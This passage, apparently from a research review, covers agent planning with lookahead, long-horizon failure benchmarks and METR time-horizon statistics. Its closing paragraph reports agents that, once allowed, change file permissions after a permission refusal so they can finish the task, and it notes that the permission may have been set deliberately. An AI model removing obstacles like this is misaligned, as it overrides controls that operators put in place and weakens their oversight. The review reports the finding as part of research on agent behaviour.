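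The researchers tested four strategies. Single-step choice follows the link that looks best. Beam search keeps several promising paths but still ranks them by their immediate scores. Simple lookahead simulates a few steps of each option. Their own method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does, and by default simulates paths three steps long. A language model compares the paths, and FLARE uses the resulting scores to revise the estimated value of each path's first action. It then takes one real step and plans again.

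| Strategy | Took a misleading first step | Average position of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | Step 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | Step 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | Step 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | Step 3.2 | 29.7% |

The misleading steps were links that scored well immediately but led to a worse part of the graph. When the researchers forced every strategy to take the right first step, the strategies performed equally well, so the early choice accounted for much of the difference. FLARE improved average accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points over single-step choice on each of three sets of questions. Even with FLARE, agents failed to recover from about 70% of first errors.

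Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the highest immediate score can be arbitrarily worse than following the best policy. Their proof allows scores that are unrelated to long-term value. If an agent's scores matched the value Q that a planner would calculate for each action, choosing the highest score would be the best policy. A language model trained on the outcomes of whole tasks might learn scores close to Q, and its written reasoning can also cover later steps.

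Their results in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes tasks through text commands, support this objection. A standard step-by-step agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, so explicit lookahead was hardly better than suitable training in this environment.

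The knowledge-graph comparisons used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which were already old in early 2026 and were not trained to reason at length before answering. The experiments included no broken tools. Lookahead might help an agent choose another route after a refused request. But a planner that assumes every database query returns the full table would still treat a partial table as complete.

### Where longer tasks break

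Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON to measure how success changes as tasks get longer. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so an agent that repeats itself does not make the task longer. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

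Success declined gradually and then dropped sharply, but the point of the drop varied by setting. Success on web tasks collapsed after very small extensions, and success on simulated robot tasks also fell quickly. Performance on operating-system and database tasks lasted longer. A sharp drop alone does not show that long tasks introduce new kinds of failure. An agent that completes each part of a task 60% of the time will complete four parts in a row only about 13% of the time if the parts are independent.

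In one failed operating-system run, the system denied the agent permission to run a command, and the agent continued with commands that relied on the change it had not made. A robot makes a similar error when it fails to grasp an object but still moves its empty gripper to the plate. In a failed database run, the agent did not exclude deleted records from an intermediate table, and it used that table in every later calculation.

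A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. About 72.5% were problems during execution, such as misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly or building on an earlier mistake. The rest involved limited memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory problems become dominant as tasks get longer, but these percentages combine tasks of all lengths, so they cannot show this change. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Two human experts scored 0.61 for agreement on a sample of 40 failures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

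Agents can fail at long tasks even when they don't have to work out a plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. The models became more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes, possibly because language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before. The compounding-error bounds for imitation learning describe a related problem, in which a mistake takes a learner to an unfamiliar state.

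Larger models were just as prone to this effect. Models that could reason before answering were less affected by their earlier errors and could carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Results for models without such reasoning, including many from before 2025, may therefore exaggerate how quickly newer agents fail.

### What a constant error rate predicts

Long tasks should be very difficult for an agent if a single mistake ruins them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps, and an even chance of completing 69. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a small improvement per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task that an agent can complete.

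The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. If earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, an agent that has begun to go wrong will do worse than calculated. If the agent notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, 99% accuracy per step has the same effect as 99.9%.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, provides data for testing the assumption. It measures the length of a task by how long a person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of this human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is then

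S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is

h · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a difference he considers within the margin of error. In METR's original study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while a constant failure rate predicts a factor of about 3.1.

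A larger gap could mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task progresses. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord adopted this view in 2026. But the same gap can arise if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord had already raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

An agent's failure rate can seem to fall with task length even if it is constant within every task. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 20 minutes on the harder half of its tasks and 180 minutes on the easier half. Across all tasks, its success rate falls to 80% at about 12.5 minutes and to 50% at about 50 minutes, four times that length. The failure rate seems to fall because the hard tasks produce most of the failures at short lengths, while the easy tasks provide most of the successes at long ones.

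Zhao proves that METR's usual type of curve cannot separate these explanations and proposes using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, as does requiring two independent runs to succeed. The success rate for pairs of runs should therefore match the single-run rate on tasks twice as long, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the failure rate falls during a task, the success rate for pairs should match the single-run rate on tasks more than twice as long.

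For five leading models in METR's older data, the pairs instead matched tasks less than twice as long. This is evidence against a falling failure rate if the runs are independent and the mix of difficulties does not change with task length. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao notes that human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty, which would produce the same pattern. Repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends heavily on the particular task, and less on random errors during a run than the 99% calculation suggests.

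Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans also affects the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) roughly estimated that correcting for this uncertainty could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by 30% and raise their 80% horizons by 20%. A gap of four to six times would then shrink to between 2.3 and 3.5 times, a range that includes the gap expected from a constant failure rate. METR could not rule out that either correction should be zero.

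An 80% horizon can also mean two different things when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty for its length from average success over all tasks of that length. In Moss's model, both definitions give the same 50% horizon, but their 80% horizons differ by a factor of roughly ten because very hard tasks lower the average. A reply to Moss's post describes another statistical model that averages over all tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. The choice of statistical model can therefore matter more than the difference between a ratio of three and a ratio of four.

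### Agents that get past a fault

Agents in 2026 can complete long tasks that they would almost always fail if they made frequent mistakes and could not correct them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a task of that length took 500 steps, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time and could not correct its mistakes would finish it less than 1% of the time. To succeed half the time, an agent must make far fewer mistakes, correct many of them, or both.

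Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake and less likely to repeat an unsuccessful action. However, agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out important information themselves. An API that ignores a filter without returning an error creates both difficulties.

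A time horizon of many hours also does not mean an agent is reliable enough to work alone. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. With a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks would reach 98% only on tasks of about 28 minutes or less.

Kaynar and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence that agents can switch tools. Agents gave the correct answer in 58.6% of runs with a missing-file fault and 55.6% of runs in which a program stopped with an error. Repeating the faulty call never worked in these runs, so the agent must have reached the answer another way in most of the successful runs.

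In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, most of them from 2025, access to more than 5,000 tools, including tools for email and software development. During the tasks, they introduced timeouts, usage limits and temporary outages. A second copy of each model helped by dividing the task into subgoals, tracking progress and giving corrective feedback. Recovery rates ranged from 50.6% for GPT-4o mini to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Gemini 3 Pro at 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 83.7%.

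Xi and colleagues measured planning by how well a model divided a task into subgoals, and they conclude that the models planned well but executed poorly. This seems to contradict Wang, Wu and colleagues, but a model can write a sensible list of subgoals without comparing the outcomes of different actions. GPT-4o mini scored almost as well as the best models on planning, yet it made the most tool calls and completed the least, because it kept calling tools without using the results.

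Agents can remove an obstacle instead of working around it. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly after a permission refusal 81.9% of the time, up from 9.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 0% to 4.2%. In a real system, someone may have set the permission deliberately and may not want an agent to change it.
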